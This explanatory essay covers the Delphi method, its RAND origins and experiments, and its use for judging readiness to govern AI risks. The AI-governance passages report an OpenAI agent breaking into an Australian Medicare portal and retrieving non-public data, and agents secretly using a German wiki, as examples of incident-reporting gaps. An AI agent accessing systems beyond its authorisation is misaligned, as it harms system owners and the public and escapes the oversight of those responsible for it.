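# The Delphi Method and Its Use in Judging Readiness to Govern Risks

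## What a Delphi study is and what readiness to govern a risk means

The Delphi method is a way to collect judgements from a group of experts without bringing them together in a room. A facilitator, who may be one person or a team, sends a questionnaire to a panel of experts, who answer it privately. The facilitator summarises the answers and the reasons for them, sends the summary back without names, and asks the questions again. Each pass of the questionnaire through the panel is called a round. The method was developed in the early 1950s by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. One of them, Norman Dalkey, later called the name somewhat misleading because there was little oracular about the procedure (*The Delphi Method*, Dalkey 1969).

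By then companies were using it to forecast technology, and other organisations were trying it in education, transport and public health. Researchers now also ask Delphi panels how severe the risks of artificial intelligence are, who should act on them, and which safeguards could work. The panels' answers bear on whether a society is ready to govern a risk, so readiness needs a definition too.

### Four features, and what is wrong with committees

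Khodyakov (2023) lists four features of the method: anonymity, repeated rounds of questions, feedback to the participants, and a statistical summary of the group's answer. RAND's researchers chose these features to make the method an alternative to committees.

A committee's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, cited psychological studies that found no significant correlation between people's influence on a group and their competence in the subject. A Delphi study keeps panelists anonymous to reduce this deference. A panelist who reads an objection in the facilitator's summary cannot tell how senior its author is, and so has to judge it by the argument alone. Participants in RAND's experiments sat in separate cubicles, as a photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows.

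People also dislike abandoning a view they have stated in public, which *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) lists among the persistent problems of discussion groups. Someone who changes her mind in a meeting contradicts what everyone heard her say earlier. Repeated private rounds make it easier to change her mind, because each new questionnaire gives her a chance to revise her answer and only the facilitator can see that she has done so.

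Controlled feedback reduces what Dalkey called noise, meaning talk in a meeting that serves somebody's interests or is beside the point. The facilitator passes on ratings and reasons and leaves out the rest. But the person who writes the questions and decides what goes back to the panel has a good deal of power over the result, and the panelists cannot see what the summary omits.

The statistical summary reduces pressure to conform. A committee that must issue one opinion encourages its members to compromise, whereas a Delphi facilitator computes the group's answer from the individual ones, so nobody has to give in for the study to end. Dalkey considered it normal for opinions to still differ in the last round. The summary does not remove the pressure entirely, because showing people the group's answer also pushes them to conform. Dalkey conceded that he could not say how much of the usual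 convergence came from that pressure, how much from thinking again, and how much from new information.

### One question through four rounds

Brown follows the question "What will the world's population be in 2000?" through a whole study. She simplified the example from a forecasting exercise RAND ran a few years earlier.

The facilitator first chooses the panel, in this case specialists in sociology, demography and population growth. Brown calls this choice an intricate problem even when the field is well defined, because expertise might mean standing among peers, years of experience, access to information or self-rated competence. In the first round, each panelist gives a figure and rates their own competence on the question from 1 (most competent) to 4.

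The facilitator then calculates the median and the interquartile range. Suppose seven panelists answer 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 7 and 12 billion. The median is the middle answer, 5.5 billion. The interquartile range is the distance between the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. By the usual textbook rule, those values are 4.5 and 7 billion, so the range is 2.5 billion. The answer of 12 billion pulls the average up to about 6.3 billion but leaves the median at 5.5 billion.

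In the second round, the panelists see the median and the interquartile range, revise their figures if they wish, and give their reasons. Brown's panelists with low estimates cited birth control, growing prosperity, better education in developing countries, and losses from war and disease. Those with high estimates expected medical advances, slow acceptance of birth control, better farming, and a world government that would distribute food efficiently. In the third round, the facilitator gives the panelists a summary of these reasons and asks which they find unconvincing and why. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the facilitator invites panelists outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answers.

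By this stage the panelists have begun to reveal the reasoning behind their estimates. Brown's panelists expected the death rate to fall from 19 per thousand to somewhere between 10 and 17, and the birth rate from 36 to somewhere between 15 and 26. Combining the extremes of these ranges gives anything from a slowly shrinking population to one growing by 1.6 percent a year. Two panelists could therefore forecast the same total population while expecting quite different birth and death rates. Dalkey thought the method unusually efficient at uncovering the implicit models behind such forecasts, which may be more useful to a policymaker than the population figure.

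In the fourth round, the panelists read the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The facilitator reports the median of these estimates as the group's answer, ideally with the remaining spread and the arguments on each side. Dalkey defended the median on the grounds that it is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further off, and the same reasoning applies if the truth lies below it. He admitted that this is a very weak guarantee. If every panelist's estimate is too high, for example, the median is too high as well.

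Later studies vary the design. Many facilitators declare a consensus when agreement meets a numerical rule, which differs from study to study. Some stop once answers are stable, or hardly change between rounds, whether or not the panel agrees. Attrition, the loss of panelists between rounds, can make agreement look stronger than it is if the dissenters are the ones who leave. A Policy Delphi aims to bring out opposing positions instead of seeking agreement, and a real-time Delphi replaces separate rounds with online answers that panelists can revise at any time. Brown partly foresaw the real-time Delphi in 1968, when she imagined giving each expert a console connected to a computer.

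### Polls, meetings, markets and tournaments

In a poll, respondents answer only once. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute, published a good example in July 2026. Between 30 April and 16 June, it had asked its members and those of an international network of similar institutes what they expected of AI and its governance in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, took ten to twelve minutes. CFR promised not to attribute answers by name without permission, and respondents could explain some of their answers. The survey thus had anonymity and a statistical summary, but no feedback or second round.

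This hardly mattered for the question on governance, where more than 80 percent of respondents put the coherence of international AI governance in 2035 in the lower half of a scale from 0 to 100, with a median of 29. Respondents were split on who will be able to build the most advanced systems. Forty-six percent leaned towards a world of two or three such actors and 54 percent towards one of dozens, with only 10 percent near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree over whether scaling laws will hold, that is, whether larger models with more data and computing power will keep improving reliably, or that they may have understood "diffusion" differently. A single poll can't show whether the split is a real disagreement about the future or largely a fault in the question. A Delphi facilitator would have sent both groups' answers and reasons back to the respondents and,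 if necessary, reworded the question.

The survey's other weakness was the age mix of its respondents, which more rounds would not have fixed. Any Delphi panel can have the same weakness. Only 32 percent of respondents aged 65 and over expected capability to stay concentrated, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64. The oldest group was also the largest. If CFR's respondents had been younger, a majority would probably have expected capability to stay concentrated.

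People in a meeting get plenty of feedback and can ask one another what they mean, but nothing stops the loudest person from dominating. Dalkey presumed that people would exchange more information face to face, but in his small trial the discussion groups were no more accurate than the questionnaire groups.

Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments also differ from a Delphi study in that they reward participants for being right. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Tournament organisers collect probabilities from entrants and rank them once the outcomes are known. Some let entrants read each other's reasoning, which makes a tournament rather similar to a Delphi study. But markets and tournaments need questions that somebody can settle on a stated date, such as whether a binding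 AI treaty will be in force by 2035. Many questions about readiness are more like whether a proposed safeguard would be workable for a small company, which nobody can settle unless someone tries it. This is a good reason to put them to a Delphi panel, but it also makes it hard to find out later whether the panel was right.

### Readiness in five parts

Risk governance means the institutions, rules and practices a society uses to identify, assess, reduce and respond to a risk. Readiness means having what is needed for this in place, and it has five parts.

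The people who would have to act need to know what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Somebody must have an assigned duty to act, because if three agencies each think a danger is another's responsibility, in practice none of them takes it on. Those with the duty need legal powers, such as the power to demand information or stop a release. They need measures that would reduce the risk and that companies and officials could carry out. They also need enough staff, skills, money and speed to enforce those measures and respond to problems.

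One of these parts can exist without the others. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act assigns providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk a duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the European Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had reported one such incident, but the Commission would not say when it had received the report. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the company had met its duty.

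A survey answer is hard to use when it combines the different parts of readiness. Respondents to CFR's survey rated regulators, courts and civic infrastructure in different countries all at once, as of 2035. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep pace, and CFR cited that figure when it concluded that no one is prepared to govern the AI capabilities that could be coming. The figure is a forecast, though, so it is weak evidence about present readiness. Someone who thinks regulators lack powers and someone who thinks they have powers but no staff could both have chosen "badly lagging", and a legislature would need to know which of them was right.

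A lawyer can check assigned duties and legal powers against the statutes without a panel. Expert judgement is more useful for assessing the severity of an emerging risk, measures nobody has tried, and whether an agency could cope with an emergency it has not yet faced.

### Thin evidence and private knowledge

Dalkey sorted the information that reaches a decision-maker into three kinds: knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it; speculation, which has almost none; and opinion, which has some basis but not enough to count as knowledge. He thought analysts had decent methods for handling knowledge but almost none for opinion, which they tended either to dismiss as speculation or to leave to somebody's "wisdom". The Delphi method was an attempt to refine opinion instead. Khodyakov describes the same use today, with expert consensus often standing in for empirical evidence where there is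 none.

Dalkey himself observed that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any of its members, and Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The case for using it on a new risk is that officials will act on somebody's opinion anyway, and a record of many opinions with their reasons seems better than one adviser's hunch.

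A further argument for using Delphi panels on AI is that people inside the laboratories have some evidence that outsiders lack, and a panel would let them share it anonymously. Developers run the tests, keep the logs and are usually the first to learn that a system has misbehaved. In September 2026, Nolan reports, no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting them, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

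An Australian case from 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. In the early hours of 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, they emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after the email.

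The harm was small, but the incident was still informative as a test of readiness. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's review found no access to patient records and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI knew about the incident for four weeks before the government did, and its chief strategy officer later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The message then took nine more days to reach the people in government who needed it, which suggests a problem of capacity. Duties and powers came later still. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident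 Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that a dedicated regulator with significant penalties was still only planned.

A Delphi panel might have closed only part of the gap. Suppose a panel conducted in writing in late August had included an OpenAI employee who knew about the portal, and the facilitator had asked how likely it was that a developer's agent would break into a government system within a year. Anonymity would have removed her fear of being quoted, but not her duty of confidentiality to her employer, which covers what she discloses even if her name is not on it. She could have answered "95 percent" but could not have explained why. In a related case, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about agents that had taken over a German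 wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

Her rating then has very little effect, because the median doesn't depend on how far an answer lies from the middle. This protects the group from wild guesses, but it also limits the influence of the one panelist who knows. If the facilitator asks her to justify an answer outside the interquartile range, she has to stay silent or offer a weaker public reason, and the others see an outlier with little or no support. Nobody can check her answer, either. A colleague who wanted to protect the company could enter 5 percent just as anonymously, and the summary wouldn't reveal the conflict of interest. Self-ratings of competence don't help much, since Dalkey's early work found no significant correlation between them and individual accuracy, although subgroups of more confident panelists did slightly better than the whole group.

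The argument from private knowledge holds for know-how. An engineer can usually say how long a safety test takes, or which monitoring rule her colleagues would quietly work around, without revealing a secret, and other engineers on the panel can dispute it. The argument fails for confidential facts, such as the Medicare breach before 10 September. A facilitator might recover a little of this information by reporting laboratory staff's ratings separately, since a wide gap between their ratings and everyone else's would prompt questions. But of the 232 people who described themselves in CFR's survey, only 10 percent, or about 23, worked for AI laboratories or infrastructure companies. The same share of a panel of twenty or thirty would be two or three people, and reporting their ratings separately would come close to identifying them.

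## The first experiment: RAND's estimate of bombs needed, 1951

In 1951 Norman Dalkey and the logician Olaf Helmer, both of RAND, ran the first Delphi panel, which had seven members and worked in secret. They asked the panel to estimate, from a Soviet planner's point of view, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Dalkey and Helmer, whom RAND's catalogue lists as Helmer-Hirschberg, published their account in *Management Science* as *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

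### Horse races and an oracle

RAND had already tried to combine expert opinions in a little-known in-house project on horse racing, according to a history of the method by Theodore Gordon, who later worked with Helmer on long-range forecasts. The researchers wanted to combine the forecasts of racing handicappers into one that would be more likely to be right than any single handicapper's. Racing suited the purpose because the forecasts came out daily and the researchers could check them within 24 hours. They could score each handicapper, try several ways of combining their opinions, and keep the method that did best.

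The questionnaire method came next. According to *Delphi technique* (McKiernan, 2007), RAND's teams had run into trouble by applying numerical forecasting to complex problems before anyone had established precise laws on which to build the models. They turned to how to use groups of experts efficiently and reliably. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) describes the people who took this up as logicians and mathematicians who wanted to assess how well groups of experts could predict.

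The Air Force paid for the work, which was called Project Delphi (Linstone and Turoff, 1975). Delphi was the site of the most revered oracle in ancient Greece, where a priestess answered visitors' questions on behalf of the god Apollo. Dalkey had good reason to find the name misleading, since the method asks experts to explain and reconsider their answers, and nobody asked this of the priestess.

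### Seven experts in a Soviet planner's place

Linstone and Turoff quote the panel's original task, which was to select "an optimal U. S. industrial target system" and then estimate the number of bombs needed. A planner who picked the best targets would need fewer bombs than one who picked badly, so the word "optimal" made this a question about what a competent enemy could do. A forecast of what the Soviet Union would do in a war might have given a quite different number.

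*Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, has the fullest description of the panel. It lists four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Presumably the economists could judge how the loss of steel or electricity would affect the arms industry, and the vulnerability specialist could judge what a blast would do to a factory. All seven had to think like a Soviet planner, but none was a specialist in Soviet planning, at least by job title.

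Dalkey and Helmer gave the panel a series of in-depth questionnaires, with what they called "controlled opinion feedback" in between. Their stated aim was the most reliable consensus the group could reach. The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs of the size dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, heise online reports. By the end the answers lay between 167 and 360, so the ratio of highest to lowest fell from 100 to just over 2.

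The same article overstates the question when it describes the panel as estimating how many bombs would destroy the United States. The figures of 167 and 360 apply only to the question about munitions output. A country can lose much of that output and still function, and an expert asked about destruction would also have had to consider deaths, food supply and government.

The Air Force needed to know whether the Soviet Union could cripple American munitions production by the middle of the decade, and even the final range of 167 to 360 bombs left this open. Before 1953, American intelligence analysts tentatively expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 bombs of roughly Nagasaki's power some time in 1953, and about 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. That stockpile might have been enough if the attack required 167 bombs, but the Soviet Union would have had to wait longer if it required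 360.

The panel dealt with only one part of readiness, knowledge of the danger. The estimate might have helped officials decide how urgently to protect or disperse factories, but it could not show which agency had the duty to do so, whether that agency could compel a factory owner to move, or how long the move would take.

### How a hundredfold disagreement can shrink

Experts can differ much more on a total than on any of the assumptions behind it. Suppose two experts each multiply the number of factories the bombers must destroy by the bombs needed for each, then divide by the share of bombs that reach their targets. The first thinks 50 factories would be enough, allows one bomb for each and assumes that every bomb arrives, so her answer is 50. The second thinks 500 factories must be destroyed, allows two bombs for each and expects only one bomb in five to arrive, so his answer is 5,000.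 Their totals differ by a factor of 100, but no single assumption differs by more than a factor of ten.

If the facilitator asks for the two experts' assumptions as well as their totals, she can find out where they disagree and send both of them the same study of American air defences. Suppose they read it and accept that half the bombs would arrive. Their answers become 100 and 2,000, and the gap falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20, although neither expert has changed their mind about American industry.

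This is an improvement if the study is right. If it is wrong and only a quarter of the bombs would arrive, both experts now give half the number that their other assumptions imply, and the gap between them is still a factor of 20. The facilitator could not detect the shared error from the spread of the answers, because she introduced it into both.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of asking more people. If *n* experts make errors of the same typical size σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*). With seven experts and independent errors, this is about 38 percent of one expert's error. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 76 percent, and even a panel of a hundred would reduce it only to 71 percent. Feedback gives people common information, which may make each of them more accurate but also makes their final answers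 less independent. Seven similar estimates after several rounds are therefore weaker evidence than seven similar estimates from people who have never seen one another's answers.

### Why RAND had no data

Nobody had attacked an industrial economy with a large number of atomic bombs. The bombs dropped on two Japanese cities in 1945 provided evidence about blast and fire, but very little about how losing many plants at once would affect a national arms industry. The analyst also had to guess how quickly managers would repair damaged plants or shift production elsewhere.

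Linstone and Turoff write that RAND could instead have collected a great deal of data on American industry and built a computer model of the attack. But collecting the data would have been very expensive, and the model would have been almost too large for the computers of the early 1950s. They add that even a finished model would have needed many subjective estimates of Soviet intelligence and policy, which would have dominated its results. Readers might have found this guesswork harder to see among the model's inputs than in a direct estimate.

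Two years later, the government still needed to answer a broader version of the question. In January 1953 the National Security Council set up a special subcommittee to evaluate how much direct injury the Soviet Union could inflict on the United States up to July 1955, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II*.

Questions about an engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI system are difficult for much the same reasons. Nobody can cause the disaster to measure it, milder past events may be poor guides, and a detailed model still depends on someone's judgement about how attackers and officials would behave. Linstone and Turoff thought RAND's original justification still held in the 1970s wherever accurate information was missing or expensive, or where subjective inputs would dominate a model anyway. They gave health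 care evaluation as an example.

The bomb question had an advantage over many later ones because some of its parts were ordinary facts. Analysts could find out where the main plants were and how much they produced, and engineers could test what blast pressure wrecks a machine hall. Facilitators do best to settle such facts first and ask the panel only about the rest. Otherwise, the final range of estimates combines avoidable ignorance with uncertainty that research could not remove.

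### Agreement without an answer to check

The handicappers' forecasts could be checked against race results every afternoon, but the bomb estimate was never tested because the attack did not take place. The true number could have been 40, 200 or 1,000. The narrowing of the estimates from a factor of 100 to a factor of about two is evidence that the experts came closer to agreement, but not that their estimates became more accurate.

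Harold Sackman, himself a RAND researcher, thought this temptation was a basic fault of the method. In *Delphi Critique* (1975) he described Delphi agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and he considered the accuracy of any Delphi estimate suspect unless somebody could check it against an independent measure. He illustrated false consensus with the autokinetic effect, in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. When people judge together how far it has moved, their estimates settle around a common figure, even though the light has not moved at all.

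The comparison is useful but somewhat unfair to RAND's panel. People watching the light have no information except each other's answers, whereas an economist who learns from a vulnerability specialist that machine tools survive better than roofs has a good reason to change her estimate. But both processes produce the same narrowing of answers. Dalkey later admitted that he could not separate conformity from fresh thought, and this problem is especially serious in his first study because RAND had only one small panel. A second panel that answered the same questions without feedback would have given some idea of how much of the change in estimates came from the feedback.

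Sackman also asked whether facilitators should publish the full spread of first-round answers, and in this case they clearly should. A general who hears only that the final estimates were between 167 and 360 bombs will think the experts understood the problem fairly well. If the general also hears that the first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, he or she will ask what changed the experts' minds, and how much of the change was due to material the facilitators supplied.

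Linstone and Turoff warn that facilitators can spoil a study by imposing their own view of the problem through too tightly specified a structure, summarising the answers badly, or ignoring disagreements until discouraged dissenters drop out. Linstone and Turoff are less worried about outright dishonesty. They argue that any study depends on honest analysts, and that misrepresentation is probably more likely to be noticed in a Delphi summary than in an ordinary group report.

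That defence is reasonable for a published study, since panelists can compare the summary with what they remember writing and other researchers can question it. It hardly applies to the 1951 experiment, because few people outside the project could have noticed a slanted summary. RAND's report, *The Use of Experts for the Estimation of Bombing Requirements*, stayed top secret for ten years, according to heise online, and then came out only in shortened form. The secrecy also slowed the spread of the method, which outsiders mostly discovered through a RAND forecasting study of 1964.

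The armed forces' reactions are little help in judging the estimate's accuracy either. According to heise online, the Navy, which flew its aircraft from carriers, rejected the report, while the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed it. Each service took the position that suited its weapons and budget. The Air Force had also commissioned the research, so its approval should count for even less.

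### The philosophical case for expert judgement

Eight years after the bomb study, Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher published a general defence of using experts. It appeared in *Management Science* (Helmer and Rescher 1959), and RAND issued it the following year as *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1960). Helmer and Rescher used "inexact sciences" to mean most of the social sciences, along with applied fields such as engineering and medicine.

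Helmer and Rescher began from the view that all science aims to explain past events and predict future ones objectively. In an exact science, explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. An astronomer who knows the laws of motion and the positions of the sun, earth and moon can use the same calculation to explain last year's eclipse and predict next year's. Helmer and Rescher denied that explanation and prediction are linked in this way in the inexact sciences. A historian who could not have predicted the collapse of a wartime industry may still explain it convincingly. An experienced nurse may predict which patients will get worse without being able to explain how she knows.

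They reasoned that if prediction can work without a full explanation, the inexact sciences may develop tools for prediction alone. One such tool is the systematic use of expert judgement. Another is what they called pseudo-experimentation, in which researchers simulate a situation they cannot create, for instance by having people play out a conflict as a game. The bomb study used a little of both, since its experts gave their judgement while acting as an imaginary Soviet planner.

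Linstone and Turoff called this a largely Lockean justification, after John Locke, the English philosopher who traced knowledge to experience. In this view, a group can build knowledge by pooling its members' observations, and agreement among them is evidence for their conclusions. Linstone and Turoff found this adequate for ordinary technological forecasting but thought that newer kinds of Delphi study needed a broader basis. One alternative in their book is Hegelian, or dialectical, inquiry, in which people seek understanding through the conflict between opposing positions. That suits a Policy Delphi much better, because its facilitator would learn little from a panel that agreed too soon.

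Helmer and Rescher's argument is a strong reply to the view that a forecast is worthless without a theory behind it. People sensibly rely on the nurse, even if she cannot explain her judgment, because she has often been right before. A handicapper likewise has a record of hundreds of races. The argument helps least with the bomb estimate, because nobody in 1951 had a record of predicting the results of a nuclear attack on an industrial economy. It could justify asking the seven experts without settling how far to believe them.

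Helmer could have answered that the experts had track records on related questions, such as blast damage to buildings or the effects of wartime shortages. Those records are some evidence of how reliable the experts' estimates were, stronger for the parts of the problem closest to those questions and weak for the choices of a Soviet planner. They also concern the experts as individuals, so they do not show whether questionnaires and feedback made the group's answer better than a simple average of their first guesses. RAND could investigate that only with questions whose answers somebody already knew, and Dalkey turned to such experiments in the 1960s.

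## Whether feedback makes a panel more accurate

In the spring and summer of 1968, RAND paid students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate numbers that the researchers had already looked up. Dalkey wanted to know whether a second round with feedback makes a group's answer more accurate or only makes its members agree more. The bomb study could not settle this, because nobody knew the true number.

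### Students and the almanac

The students had to estimate, for example, how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, how many suicides the United States reported in 1967, and how many women were marines at the end of the Second World War. Hardly anyone knows such figures, but most people know something relevant, such as roughly how many people live in Africa, so the questions were a fair stand-in for what Dalkey called opinion. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people took part, and a group usually answered twenty questions. His summary gives totals of ten experiments and about 350 questions, while a later chapter gives eleven and about 300. Between rounds the researchers told each group only its median and quartiles, unless the experiment called for more.

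First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback the answers were much closer together, and the medians also improved, though by less. In the main comparison, which covered 220 questions, the median became more accurate on 89, became less accurate on 51 and did not change on 80, so 64 percent of the changes were improvements. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result, and losses did not outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups. But the median did not improve on about three questions in five, and Dalkey admitted that the gain was not particularly impressive. Feedback helped most when a group had started far from the truth. When the first median was already very accurate, the second was on average slightly worse, so Dalkey suggested that facilitators might do better to skip the second round on such questions if they could identify them.

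A second round also gives people a chance to think again, and that alone might have produced the gain. To test this, the researchers had two groups answer the same questions twice without hearing anything about the first round. Thinking again did not help. The group that waited 24 hours improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and the group that waited half an hour improved on four and got worse on seven. Dalkey added that the same groups showed definite improvement once they received feedback in a third round, but his figures support this only for the half-hour group, which improved on nine questions and got worse on five. The 24-hour group improved on six and got worse on six.

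The evidence that face-to-face discussion makes a panel less accurate is weaker than its reputation suggests. Ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion group's consensus was closer on 7. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. In another experiment, students met in groups of two or three after a round of feedback. The feedback had improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four, and the discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

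Dalkey also cited a doctoral study by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups did better on 13, and the groups that could use any method they liked did better on 2. When the Delphi groups later met to talk, their forecasts got worse in 7 of 9 cases, while the other groups' forecasts improved in 6 of 9 after the same kind of meeting. Discussion may therefore help people who have not yet pooled their views in an orderly way, but mostly add noise once they have.

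None of these students was an expert, and almanac questions have answers that already exist. A later experiment came closer to real forecasting. Eight groups of about twenty students answered short-range prediction questions, 32 of which the researchers could eventually score. Feedback improved the groups' answers about as often as it had with almanac questions, and worsened them about half as often. This result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers nobody has seen, because the questions concerned the near future, where people can draw on recent trends.

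### The forecasts of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964) had already run a much more ambitious exercise with real experts, described in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They asked six panels for forecasts up to fifty years ahead on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space travel, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round. When the facilitators repeated a question, the interquartile range of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width.

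Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel when a machine would be able to comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then added a note that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In the fourth round the median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

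No machine could do this in 1990 or 2000. AI models that can read a printed page of questions and diagrams came into wide use only in 2023, so the panel was more than thirty years too early, however one scores those models. The third-round range did reach the right decade. By the end the panel agreed much more closely, but about three-quarters of the answers were for 2000 or earlier.

The result was better for a question about genes. The science panel first gave 1993 as its median date for correcting some hereditary defects by chemically modifying genes. In the next round the median moved to 2000 and stayed there, while the range narrowed in two steps from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. In 2000, French doctors reported that they had treated infants with an inherited immune deficiency by inserting a working gene into their cells. The final version of the question asked only when such a treatment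 would be feasible, so the revised median was right almost to the year and closer than the first. The improvement can't be credited to feedback alone, because the facilitators sharpened the wording at the same time and some members of the panel changed.

The table sets these two forecasts beside five others from the same study.

| Forecast | Median date (middle half of answers) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
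| Global satellite communication | 1968 (1967–1970) | In place by 1969 |
| Effective fertility control by a pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 (1970–1983) | The pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not by 2000 |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved |
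| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | First clear success reported in 2000 |

The panels did well when a schedule already existed. Gordon and Helmer attributed the space panel's close agreement about the next fifteen years to the firm timetable its members were working to. Beyond that timetable, the specialists' knowledge helped little. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the panels' forecasts includes a permanent base on the moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000.

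The population panel made the opposite mistake and expected too little change. Its forecasts imply 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the true figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Brown's simplified version of this exercise started from birth and death rates of 36 and 19 per thousand, which imply growth of 1.7 percent a year. Simply extending that growth from 1963 would have given a more accurate forecast for 2000, about 5.8 billion. Feedback did not correct the panel's error, since its first and final population curves did not differ significantly. Gordon and Helmer were uneasy about the curve for another reason, which was that it levelled off without a famine. They wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic if it had spent another round or two examining the reasons.

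Probabilities are even harder to score than dates. The war panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10 percent. No such war occurred, but that would have been the most likely outcome whether the true chance was 1 percent or 30 percent, so it doesn't show whether the estimate was accurate. The same problem arises when a panel estimates the probability of a single catastrophe.

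RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) looks back on the study and concludes that many of the predictions came true, citing artificial organs and oral contraceptives. Both examples are generous, because the pill was on the market before the panel met and, according to the final questionnaire, plastic tubes, artificial heart valves and pacemakers were already in use. A fairer assessment would grade every dated forecast by rules fixed in advance and compare the panels with a simple method such as extending the trend.

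Such work is laborious because old forecasts are often vague. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, has examined a hundred technology forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 without using the Delphi method. About 45 percent came true. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. If they meant that they expected that many to come true, they were extremely overconfident. These results do not show whether they forecast better or worse than the Delphi panels, because the panels answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder.

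### How a panel can agree on a wrong number

Suppose the true value is 100 and five experts answer 40, 60, 90, 100 and 110. Their median is 90 and their mean is 80. The facilitator reports the median, and the two experts with the lowest answers both move up to it. The answers are now 90, 90, 90, 100 and 110. The spread has shrunk from 70 to 20 and the mean has risen to 96, but the median is still 90, because it changes only if an expert's answer crosses it.

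Experts can cross the median if they are given a good reason. If one of the experts with a higher answer points out something that the two lowest had overlooked, those two may move to 100 instead of 90. The answers are then 90, 100, 100, 100 and 110, and the median is 100, which is correct. An expert who sees only the group's number can learn that her answer is unusual, but she doesn't learn why the others disagree.

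Dalkey explained why numerical feedback might still help on average. He found that students who kept their first answer tended to have been more accurate from the start than those who changed it. If the others move towards the group's average, the average moves towards the answers of those who didn't change, and so usually towards the truth. In the example, the three experts who keep their answers average exactly 100, and the group's mean rises from 80 to 96.

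This depends on the best-informed experts keeping their answers. Suppose the experts who answered 100 and 110 know the most but dislike disagreeing with the group, so they lower their answers to 90 while the other three keep theirs. The mean then falls from 80 to 74. The median remains at 90, but no one is above it any longer, and a reader of the final answers could not tell that two of the five had thought the number was higher. A bad argument can do more harm than a number alone, because if it persuades those two experts to answer 80, the median falls to 80 as well.

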